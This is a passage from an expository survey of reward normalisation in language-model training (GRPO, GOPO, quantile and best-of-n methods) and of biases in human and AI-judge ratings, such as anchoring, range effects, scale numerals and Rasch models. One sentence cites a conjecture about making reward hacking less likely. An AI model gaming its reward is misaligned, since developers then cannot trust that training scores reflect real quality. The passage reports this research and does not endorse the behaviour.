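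Noise is another reason not to divide by the spread of a group's scores. If the answers in a group are nearly equal in quality, most of the spread may be error, and dividing by a small spread magnifies that error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing it made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

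Removing the division can also badly harm training. *GDPO* (2026) describes a small model trained to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. 76% of its outputs had the correct format with the division and none did without it, although the accuracy of its calls fell by only about one percentage point. According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), the division acts as an adaptive step size, so it may help training for reasons unrelated to what the answers are worth.

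### Ranks and quantiles

Some methods also discard the spacing between rewards within a prompt. Choi, Saha and colleagues argue in *GOPO* (2026) that because reward models learn from comparisons, the order of their rewards is more trustworthy than the distances between them. GOPO gives the best answer in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. Rewards of 1, 2 and 10 therefore become −2, 0 and 2, as do rewards of 1, 2 and 3.

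Choi and colleagues used GOPO and GRPO to train models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise posts and hold conversations. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many training steps. When GPT-5 compared answers from the two methods at the same stage of training, GOPO usually won slightly more than half the time, and at best about 60%. It did worse than GRPO in some of the conversation tests.

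GOPO's gain over GRPO may come partly from larger updates as well as from better information about order. With eight answers per group, the average square of GOPO's advantages is about 1.7 times that of GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues themselves link larger updates to faster training. Comparing the two methods with their advantages scaled to the same size would show how much of the gain comes from using ranks.

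Ranks can also mislead when all the answers are good or all are bad. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) adds ranks to the reward to keep training going when scores are nearly equal. It notes that a correct answer can get a negative advantage just because the others in its group are better.

Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its quantile, the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. They estimate this share from 1 to 20 sample answers. On LeetCode programming problems, their method raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%. Ordinary DPO reached 30.2%, and REBEL, which learns from differences between raw rewards, reached 26.1%. The quantile method also had the best length-adjusted results for one of two chat models and roughly matched the best alternative for the other. But REBEL learns from pairs of answers, while the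 quantile method learns from single answers, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of quantiles alone.

Quantiles, like GRPO, hide differences in stakes between prompts. If all of a model's answers to a prompt are almost equally good, their quantiles still range from near 0 to 1. If a tenth of its answers to another prompt are lethal and the rest are harmless, the worst harmless answer's quantile is only slightly higher than that of the least bad lethal one.

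These methods ignore the original spacing between rewards and have to supply a new one, as does best-of-n. Its factor F^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) ln F), so, as *BOND* (2024) shows, best-of-n gives the same result as penalised training with ln F as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) likewise trains a model to imitate best-of-n, and notes that any strictly increasing relabelling of the original rewards leaves its training objective unchanged. *BOND* conjectures that ignoring distances between rewards makes reward hacking less likely, but it cannot correct an answer that the reward ranks too high.

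The new spacing can be chosen for a purpose. For example, *InfAlign* (2024) calibrates scores against the starting model's answers to each prompt, then transforms them to suit how people will use the model, such as with best-of-n sampling.

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Wang, Nagpal and colleagues transform rewards before adding them. They subtract a reference value from each Bradley-Terry reward, convert the result into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and take the logarithm. This changes the spacing on purpose, so that extra helpfulness counts for less once an answer is helpful. Suppose that, after the subtraction, one answer has 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while another has 1 for each. The plain sums tie at 2. After the full transformation, the sums correspond to a 12% chance that the first answer is good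 in both respects and a 53% chance for the second, if the two chances are independent. In their experiments, the transformation substantially improved training for helpfulness and harmlessness together.

### Can every goal be written as a reward?

All these methods assume that a single number can represent what the developer wants. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the stronger claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of such numbers. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what this requires. They treat a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of what an agent observes and does) and between gambles over histories.

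If preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility, some reward can represent them, but it may depend on the entire history. For a reward that depends only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. If history A is better than history B by some amount, putting the same event before both must multiply that amount by a factor between 0 and 1, and the factor can depend only on the event. Together, the five axioms determine the rewards up to a common positive factor. The rewards are therefore on a ratio scale, which is consistent with the example of the slow agent, where moving the zero changed the best route.

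Reasonable goals can break these axioms. Suppose a developer wants the most useful model that gives dangerous answers at most 1% of the time. Model A has a usefulness of 1 and is never dangerous, while model B has a usefulness of 5 and is dangerous 2% of the time, so the developer chooses A. But if half the users will get A regardless, the developer should give B to the other half, because the overall danger rate is then exactly 1% and the average usefulness is 3. This violates independence, so both choices cannot come from maximising the average of a single reward.

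Other goals cannot be expressed by a reward that scores each step separately. Suppose an editor wants both words of a two-word text to have British spelling or both to have American spelling. Let the British spellings earn b₁ and b₂ and the American ones a₁ and a₂. The two consistent texts earn b₁ + b₂ and a₁ + a₂, and the two mixed texts earn b₁ + a₂ and a₁ + b₂. The consistent texts have the same combined total as the mixed ones, so the mixed texts cannot both earn less than each of the consistent ones. A reward that takes the first word into account when scoring the second solves this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards for individual steps cannot express some tasks, and gives efficient algorithms for identifying those tasks.

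A single reward also cannot represent a developer who has no view about how to trade one value against another. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that such rewards can express only goals that involve no incomparable or incommensurable values.

### What each use requires

| Use | Information needed | What goes wrong if only order is real |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of n answers | Order within each prompt | The choice of answer is unaffected, but the rewards cannot show how large n should be |
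| Comparing models by average reward | Differences in one unit for all prompts | The labels can determine which model wins |
| Maximising total reward over several steps | Differences in one unit, and a zero when tasks vary in length | The labels determine which risks are worth taking and whether finishing early pays |
| Training with a penalty for change | Differences measured against β | The labels determine how often the model gives each answer |
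| GRPO | Relative differences within each prompt | The labels affect how strongly training favours or discourages each answer |
| Training on ranks or quantiles | Order within each prompt | Relabelling has no effect, but the method's own spacing determines the trade-offs |

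## How do anchors, labels and neighbouring items move a rating?

An average of ratings measures quality only if each score depends on the item itself. But people and AI judges can give the same item different scores within a single session because of a number they have just seen, the numerals on the scale or the other items in the batch. Some of these influences change a rater's scores but not their order, so they harm ratings more than rankings. Others can also change which of two things a person chooses.

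### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of an earlier or displayed number on a later judgment. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw a 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw a 65 estimated 45%.

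Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides also describe a rival explanation, that being asked whether the answer could be, say, 65% brings to mind facts that fit a high figure.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 measured effects, found that high and low anchors move average answers apart by 0.825 standard deviations. If the answers follow bell curves, someone who saw the high anchor will give a higher answer than someone who saw the low one about 72% of the time. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random or when people had an incentive. Li and colleagues pooled 53 studies of prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than early experiments had suggested. They also found that random anchors had less influence, but that incentives did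 not clearly reduce the effect. An earlier reviewer's score doesn't look random to the next rater, so it may be a stronger anchor than a random number.

### Arbitrary levels, sensible order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products. The students said whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to be honest.

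| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

The prices roughly tripled, but more than 95% of the students still valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the other. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level of the prices is arbitrary but they relate to one another sensibly.

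Subtracting one price from another doesn't remove the effect of the anchor. Students with the lowest anchors would pay about 1.36 times as much for the rare wine as for the average wine, and those with the highest would pay 1.35 times as much, but the gap in dollars grew from $3.09 to $9.64. The anchor therefore acted more like a change of unit than an added constant. Averaging these gaps would give a typical student with a high anchor about three times the weight of one with a low anchor.

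Experience with the item may not weaken the anchor's effect. In a second experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise and then named the smallest payment for which they would hear it again. Those who had first considered an offer of 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, and the gap between them did not shrink over nine rounds.

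In another version, people bid against one another in small auctions. Bids within each auction became more alike, but groups that had seen the high anchor kept bidding more than groups that had seen the low one. Raters who discuss their scores could likewise come to agree on an arbitrary level.

Even the zero point can be uncertain. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* reports that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample.

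### When anchors move comparisons

Ariely and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with 90 students, using three digits of each student's social security number as the anchor. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and the others asked for $5.76. The students then ranked the noise among 11 annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The anchor had no detectable effect on the noise's place in the ranking.

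In another experiment, 44 people chose between hearing a noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise. Of those who had first considered a low price for the noise, 72% chose it, compared with 64% of those who had considered a high price. This difference could easily be due to chance. But with only 22 people in each group, the experiment would usually have failed to detect a true difference of 20 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that anchors do not affect comparisons.

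An anchor did clearly change choices when it concerned the amount of one of the options. Ariely and colleagues first asked 59 people whether, hypothetically, they would rather drink a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade or listen to the noise. The question mentioned one minute of noise for half of them and three minutes for the other half. They then made a series of choices between the drink and noises of different lengths. On average, the one-minute group preferred the noise to the drink up to 82 seconds, and the three-minute group up to 162 seconds. A typical person in the one-minute group would therefore choose the drink over two minutes of noise, while a typical person in the three-minute group would choose the noise.

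The same problem could affect measuring value through trade-offs, such as finding how many typo corrections are worth one medical correction. Starting the questions at 50 typos might produce a different answer from starting at 5,000, even though every question is a plain comparison.

Rating items separately can also put them in a different order from comparing them directly. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a drink-driving conviction. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, probably because they could not tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. People who saw both preferred the second.

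### The previous item

An earlier item can affect the next score in two ways. In assimilation, the new score moves towards the previous one. In a contrast effect, an item seems better after a bad item and worse after a good one. The 90 students who priced noises with three-digit anchors did so in one of two orders:

| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
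|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The two groups began with fairly similar prices, although one was pricing a noise six times as long. Each group then adjusted from its own first price. The group that started with the shorter noise therefore wanted more for 300 seconds than the other group wanted for 600. Within each group, longer noises got higher prices, but combining prices from different people could put a shorter noise above a longer one.

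The first number people consider can affect their answers more than the latest one. The 44 people in the vise experiment had priced three different noises, considering an offer before each. One group considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other considered the same offers in reverse. Both groups considered 50 cents before the second noise, but the group that started at 10 asked for 44 cents and the group that started at 90 asked for 63. Before the third noise, the first group considered 90 cents and asked for 45, while the second considered 10 cents and asked for 63. If ratings behave like these prices, a practice item at the start of a session could affect every later score.

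### Range and frequency

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory to explain how a whole batch of items affects each rating. The theory says that raters compromise between two habits. They match the ends of the scale to the worst and best items, and they try to use each category about equally often. An item's relative position J is

J = wR + (1 − w)F.

R is the item's distance from the worst item, as a fraction of the distance between the worst and the best. F is the share of the other items that are worse. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much R counts compared with F. On a scale from 1 to 5, the predicted rating is 1 + 4J.

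Suppose an answer has a true quality of 60 on some scale, w is ½, and a rater sees the answer in a batch of five:

| Quality of the five answers | R | F | Rating of the answer worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 20, 30, 40, 60, 100 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| 20, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

R and F both rise with quality, so the ratings the theory predicts keep the order of answers within a batch. They don't keep it across batches, since the answer worth 80 in the third batch gets 3.5, the same rating as the answer worth 60 in the second.

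If only the range of a batch affected ratings, a new batch would turn every rating v into av + b. This is an admissible transformation of an interval scale, so two models rated in the same batch would keep the order of their means. Changing the frequencies, however, stretches some parts of the scale more than others. The step from 60 to 100 covers 1.5 points in the second batch and 2.5 in the third, although both batches run from 20 to 100. This uneven stretching can reverse the order of two means, as new labels did for models A and B.

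### Synthetic speech

Researchers usually evaluate synthetic speech by averaging listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) took the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems from an earlier listening test of 187 and ran a new test on each group. The group of 11 included five sets of recordings of real people.

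The 11 best systems had received no scores of 1 in the original test, but they received many when listeners heard nothing worse. The lowest-ranked of them lost 1.28 points. Listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, since they still chose high scores more often than low ones. That may be why the largest fall was already 1.05 points in the test of 93 systems and did not grow steadily as the range narrowed.

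The narrower range also made differences easier to detect. Of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems, only two differed significantly in the original test, but 25 did in the test of those 11 alone. The order of the systems also changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.31 between the two tests. This doesn't show that a narrow range reverses real differences, because both of the originally significant pairs kept their order, and the systems that changed places had not differed significantly in the original test.

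Some of the 1.28-point fall may have other causes. Cooper and Yamagishi used new listeners and didn't repeat the full test with them. They also selected systems by their original scores, which favours systems that scored high by chance the first time. They suspect that the original rank of the system with the largest fall was unreliable.

Still, an earlier experiment they describe supports the same conclusion. Three older systems each lost a full point when listeners heard them alongside four modern ones, although their order stayed the same. A speech system can therefore get a lower score in later tests because its competitors have improved.

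### The numerals on the scale

Subtracting 5 from every point turns a scale from 0 to 10 into one from −5 to +5. On an interval scale this loses no information, but people don't answer the two versions in the same way. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, analysed a survey in which 1,032 German adults rated how successful they had been in life. Both versions ran from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5, but on the −5 to +5 scale only 13% chose the equivalent numbers from −5 to 0. With both versions coded from 0 to 10, the means were 6.4 and 7.3.

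Schwarz and colleagues argue that the numerals change what the words mean. A 0 suggests a lack of success, while a −5 suggests outright failure. Students showed a similar effect when they rated their parents, so embarrassment about giving oneself a negative number is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another experiment, 22 students saw a stranger's rating of satisfaction with their own health and guessed how often the stranger had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 1.0 visits on average for a 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, and 2.2 for the equivalent −4 on the scale from −5 to 5. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* reports similar results from ratings of six politicians by post and telephone.

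Negative numerals don't always raise ratings, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for them. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) asked 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain about the effects of climate change, on scales from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". For effects on people in the world, 82% chose an answer below the midpoint on the −5 to +5 scale, compared with 71% on the 0 to 10 scale. Negative numerals lowered the mean rating on all five questions by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that people used negative numbers to show how serious they thought the problem was.

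### The length of the scale

The length of the scale matters too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, 12 graduate students and six AI judges scored the same 150 items on three scales. Raters could use fractions, so a longer scale did not allow finer distinctions. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when one set is higher, more spread out or in a different order.

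| Scale | Agreement between average human and average AI scores | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The choice of judge made a larger difference. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.816, while a small Mistral model's was 0.596. The best scale was 0–10 for open-ended chat questions and 0–100 for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, but each task had only 25 items, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

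The AI judges' scores differed between scales even after the researchers converted them all to a range from 0 to 1. The judges' agreement with themselves across scales then averaged 0.949 for toxic language but only 0.740 for the chat questions. Some of that inconsistency was probably random, because the judges' settings allowed different scores on repeated tries.

### A displayed reference for chatbot ratings

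Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, asked 77 crowd workers to rate the readability and coherence of chatbot replies. The workers could use any numbers they liked. About half of them also saw a standard reply with a score of 100. When both questions appeared on one screen, the standard raised the average rating from 58.9 to 72.9. It also raised the workers' agreement on readability, again measured by the intraclass correlation, from 0.74 to 0.92.

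A shared anchor can raise agreement without making ratings more accurate, by pulling everyone towards the same wrong number. But the shift isn't necessarily an error, because the 100 gives workers a common unit, which they lack without a standard. The workers also saw the text of the standard reply, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the number from that of the example.

### AI judges that see an earlier score

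AI judges often see earlier scores when a program asks for repeated revisions of the same text. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, all released by 2025, on 20 fixed texts. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, they saw only the text and the scoring instructions. In another, they also saw a note that described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was a random number below 4.

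The note clearly lowered the average scores of seven models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The effect was weakest for reviews of computer code.

The judges may have treated the note as a sign of rejection instead of adjusting from the earlier score. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, the note reduced the probability of a score starting with 5 from 93% to almost zero, and nearly all of that probability moved to 4. Changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. On a summarisation task, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27, as anchoring would predict. The experiment used only failing scores, so it can't show whether a high earlier score would raise the next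 one.

The texts might stay in the same order if every one carried the same kind of note, but first drafts have no earlier score to report. With GPT-4.1's average shift, a revision that deserves 4.5 would get about 4.1 and fall below a first draft that deserves 4.2.

Earlier labels can also affect judgments that involve no numbers. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories according to whether they followed the rules. On messages an older model had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 22% of the time on its own and 11% of the time when it saw the older model's label.

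### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to hide earlier scores, which is more reliable than telling a judge to ignore them. When Kapetanovic and colleagues tried such a warning on one summarisation task, seeing an earlier score still lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. The warning did stop the size of the earlier score from affecting the result. Requiring step-by-step analysis increased the fall to 0.63 points. The warning worked better for marketing messages. On a set that the older model had sorted correctly, seeing a wrong label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68% without the warning. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the label was shown.

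Asking one question at a time may weaken an anchor. When Santhanam and colleagues put readability and coherence on separate screens, the standard reply raised the average rating by 8 points instead of 14. The effect on agreement was mixed, and each group had only about 20 workers.

Describing the points on a scale helps raters understand it but doesn't prevent these effects. They appeared even though Cooper and Yamagishi's listeners had a word for every point and the judges in the 2026 anchoring experiment had a description for each band from "unacceptable" to "excellent". Schwarz and colleagues recommend matching the numerals to the meaning, using negative numbers only when the low end stands for an opposite, such as failure, rather than a lack of success. This makes the question clearer but doesn't make the points evenly spaced.

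Shuffling the items, as *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* did, spreads the influence of the previous item across the batch. Suppose each score moves a fifth of the way towards the one before it. An answer that deserves a 3 then gets 3.4 after a 5 and 2.6 after a 1. If one model's answers always follow a strong competitor's, that model gains an unfair advantage. With a different random order for each rater, these errors largely average out. Shuffling can't remove a range effect, because every order contains the same items. It also can't remove the effect of an anchor that all raters see.

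Examples and other reference items can keep the ends of the scale fixed. But in an earlier listening experiment that Cooper and Yamagishi cite, scores still changed with the proportion of good and bad samples, even though the reference samples stayed the same. Range-frequency theory predicts this because fixed examples can hold R steady while F changes.

Vignettes are short descriptions of fixed cases that every rater scores along with the real items. Suppose one rater scores an answer 4 and two vignettes 3 and 5, while another scores the answer 2 and the same vignettes 1 and 3. Both place the answer between the two vignettes, so the difference in their scores need not mean they disagree about its quality. This inference holds only if both raters understand the vignettes in the same way and each rater judges the vignettes and the answer by the same standard. The comparison also uses only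 the order of the scores, so it can't show how far the answer lies from either vignette.

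## Are the points on a rating scale evenly spaced, and does it matter?

Statisticians can estimate the spacing of a scale's categories by fitting an ordinal model to the ratings. Such a model treats each rating as a rough measure of an underlying quality that varies continuously. The ratings alone can't determine the spacing, so every such model also requires an assumption about the distribution of quality or error.

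### Thresholds

Suppose a rater scores answers from 1 to 3. In a model called ordered probit, each answer has a quality somewhere on a line, and two thresholds divide the line. An answer below both thresholds gets a 1, an answer between them gets a 2, and an answer above both gets a 3. The model also assumes that the qualities of one system's answers follow a bell curve.

Suppose model P's answers have a mean quality of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while model Q's have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2. P's answers are better on average and vary much less in quality than Q's.

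| | Share rated 1 | Share rated 2 | Share rated 3 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 84.1% | 15.7% | 0.1% | 1.16 |
| Model Q | 63.7% | 16.6% | 19.8% | 1.56 |

Q gets the higher mean rating, and would stay ahead under any numbers that kept the three categories in order, because it has more 3s and more ratings of at least 2. The error arises because the lowest category has no lower limit, so a slightly poor answer and a terrible one both get a 1. About one in eight of Q's answers has a quality below −2, compared with almost none of P's.

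An ordinal model can recover the true order. On a bell curve, 84.1% of cases lie below the point one standard deviation above the mean, and 99.9% lie below the point three above it. P's thresholds must therefore be one and three standard deviations above its mean. Since the thresholds are one unit apart, P's standard deviation and mean are both 0.5. The same steps for Q give a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 0.3. But this uses all the information in the three shares, so none is left to test whether the bell curve was the right assumption.

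### The many-facet Rasch model

Raters differ in how strict they are, and questions differ in how readily raters agree with them. The many-facet Rasch model, which builds on the work of the mathematician Georg Rasch, puts all of this on one scale. It predicts the odds that a rater chooses category k instead of the category just below it:

log(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

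Here θ is the level of the item, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the threshold for category k. Suppose the item is an answer with a level of 2, the question's difficulty and the rater's severity are both 0.5, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0. The log odds are then 1, so the rater is about 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. For a rater one unit more severe, the log odds are 0 and the two scores are equally likely.

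The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, and they can even be out of order. If a three-category question has thresholds of 1 and then −1, a rater for whom θ − δ − α is 0 chooses the bottom category 42% of the time, the middle one 16% and the top one 42%. As that value rises, the most likely response goes straight from the bottom category to the top, so in practice the question works much like a yes-or-no question.

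### People and AI models on the same scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the Rasch model to compare human and AI raters of hate speech. They started with 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The mildest questions are about sentiment and respect, and the most severe ask whether a comment dehumanises a group, calls for violence against it or calls for mass killing. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of the comments.

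The researchers fitted one scale to the people's ratings and another to the models'. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The questions were spaced similarly at the mild end. At the severe end, the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale, which suggests that the models applied a much stricter standard to those questions.

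Some of that gap might come from a difference in units. Rasch distances are measured in log odds, so they grow when raters make fewer random errors, and the nine models agreed with one another more closely than people did on nine of the ten questions. But greater consistency alone would stretch the whole scale evenly, and the mild end kept its proportions.

Individual comments show the same pattern. One used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the local language, and 65% of the human raters called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Another described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both the people and the models called it violent, but 75% of the people and only one model called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally than people do. A step at the severe end of the scale would therefore mean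 something different in an average of AI scores than in an average of human scores, even though both sets of scores rank the comments alike.

The models' thresholds were in order for the questions on sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. The questions on insult and status each had one step out of order, and the three gravest had no consistent order. Yet the models agreed well on the question about violence, scoring 0.76 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If all nine models jump from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at the same comment, they agree perfectly but never use the categories in between. High agreement is therefore no evidence that raters use all five points on a scale. People had similar trouble, and the creators of the collection had already merged the five options into two for each of the gravest questions.

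The researchers also placed the models on the human scale, using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. A severe rater on this scale is reluctant to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. Llama 3.3 70B scored −1.27 and GPT-5.4 scored −0.18, so Llama's odds of choosing the next more hateful category were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

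Severity also depended on the order of the questions and the group a comment was about. Putting the most serious questions first made most models more reluctant to flag comments, although the effect was statistically clear only for the four least capable. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up a category fell by a factor of 1.84. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and generally flagged comments about gay people less readily.

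### Does the model find an interval scale or impose one?

The Rasch model is attractive because it turns ordered categories into log odds, which look like an interval scale. That result depends on strong assumptions. The items must differ in a single underlying quality. Level, difficulty and severity must add up without interacting, so a rater who is strict about one kind of comment must be equally strict about every other kind. All raters must also be equally sensitive to differences in quality.

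When a model fits badly, statisticians usually change the model. In Rasch theory, the data must fit the model, so a bad fit is a sign that something is wrong with the questions, the raters or the concept. The AI ratings of hate speech do poorly by this standard. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated 126 adjustments for how particular AI models treated particular target groups, and 82 were statistically significant, as were 30 of 90 adjustments for particular questions. The basic Rasch model rules out such interactions.

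Even a perfect fit would not determine the spacing, because a model that multiplies its terms can fit the ratings as well as one that adds them, as with trade-offs between two attributes. If the amount of hatefulness is e^θ instead of θ, comments at 0, 1 and 2 move to 1, 2.7 and 7.4, but every predicted rating stays the same. A good fit is evidence that the log odds add, but not that each unit of log odds is the same amount of hatefulness.

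A related objection is that the distances come from the raters' inconsistency. If every rater always put the same comment in the same category, all the odds would be zero or infinite, and the ratings would give only an order. Better raters would then produce a less informative scale, which is strange if the scale is supposed to measure the comments.

The Rasch model still has an advantage over raw averages because it produces warnings when its assumptions fail. Someone who averages scores and treats the result as an amount makes the same assumption that differences add, and also assumes that the points are evenly spaced, usually without checking either.

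### AI judges that differ in sensitivity

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, drop the assumption of equal sensitivity. Their graded response model gives the probability that a judge's score is at least k:

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The threshold bₖ is the answer quality at which the judge gives a rating of k or higher half the time. The number a measures how sharply the judge separates answers on either side of a threshold. Both can differ between versions of the instructions, because a typo or a synonym might change how a judge uses the scale.

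One study tested seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and images. Each judge saw the original instructions and three versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. The first test required the range of quality behind each score to vary by at most 10% between versions. The second required a reliability of at least 0.70, meaning that at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality was real and the rest was due to uncertainty. No judge passed both tests on every criterion. On the HelpSteer2 task, GPT-4o passed both for helpfulness, with a variation of 8% and a reliability of 0.84, but failed both for coherence, with 24% and 0.67.

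High reliability here mainly means that a judge gives consistent scores under slightly different instructions, so a judge that always preferred longer answers would be rated highly reliable. Lengthening the scale from three points to five raised GPT-4o's reliability for the naturalness of conversations from 0.57 to 0.95, but extending it to seven did not consistently improve the judges' reliability further.

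Choi and colleagues then compared AI judges with people by measuring the distance in estimated quality between a typical answer with the top score and a typical answer with the bottom score. They found a larger distance for the AI judges in nearly every case and concluded that these judges perceive a wider range of quality. But much of the difference could simply reflect how sparingly a judge uses the top and bottom scores, because the method puts estimated qualities on a scale with a spread of about 1. A judge that gives the top score to the best half of the answers and the bottom score to the rest would get a distance of about 1.35, while one that gives the top score only to the best 5% and the bottom score only to the worst 5% would get about 3.9.

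For images, the correlation between human and AI scores was close to zero, and pictures that people scored higher did not always have a higher estimated quality for the AI judges. Estimating the spacing of the scale can't correct this, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

### How often does assuming even spacing mislead?

Researchers nearly always treat ratings as evenly spaced. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, checked every article mentioning "Likert" (the usual name for agreement scales) in three psychology journals. All the articles that analysed ordinal data (68, according to *Ordinal Models*) used methods designed for interval scales, whose points are evenly spaced.

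Liddell and Kruschke demonstrate several errors that can follow. A false alarm is a difference in mean ratings where the true means are equal, a miss is the opposite, and an inversion is a difference in the wrong direction. With the thresholds from the earlier example, comparisons with model P can produce all of them:

| Model | Mean quality | Spread | Mean rating | Error when compared with P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
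| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.16 | |
| R | 0.5 | 2 | 1.63 | False alarm |
| S | −1.4 | 2 | 1.16 | Miss |
| Q | 0.3 | 2 | 1.56 | Inversion |

R, S and Q are more erratic than P, and their ratings reflect their best answers much more than their worst. Liddell and Kruschke also show that averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem, because if every rating has the same floor, so does the average. They recommend ordered probit or a similar model. Their demonstrations prove that these errors can happen, but don't establish how common they are.

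Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, estimated how much treating ratings as evenly spaced harms studies of computer-written text. They cite a survey in which up to 84% of papers treated agreement scales as interval data. They took realistic values for the thresholds between rating points, and for the variation between raters and texts, from existing collections of ratings. They simulated 100 experiments for each of many study designs and counted how often each analysis detected a true difference between two systems.

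The ordinal model detected the difference more often than the standard analysis in every design, and its advantage was largest when differences were small and ratings varied a lot. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the standard analysis did with 100. Small differences were common in the real data, where 9 of 12 systems had an estimated effect of less than three-quarters of the distance between neighbouring thresholds. A study with 100 texts and three ratings of each would need an ordinal model to detect an effect of that size 80% of the time, unless the ratings varied unusually little.

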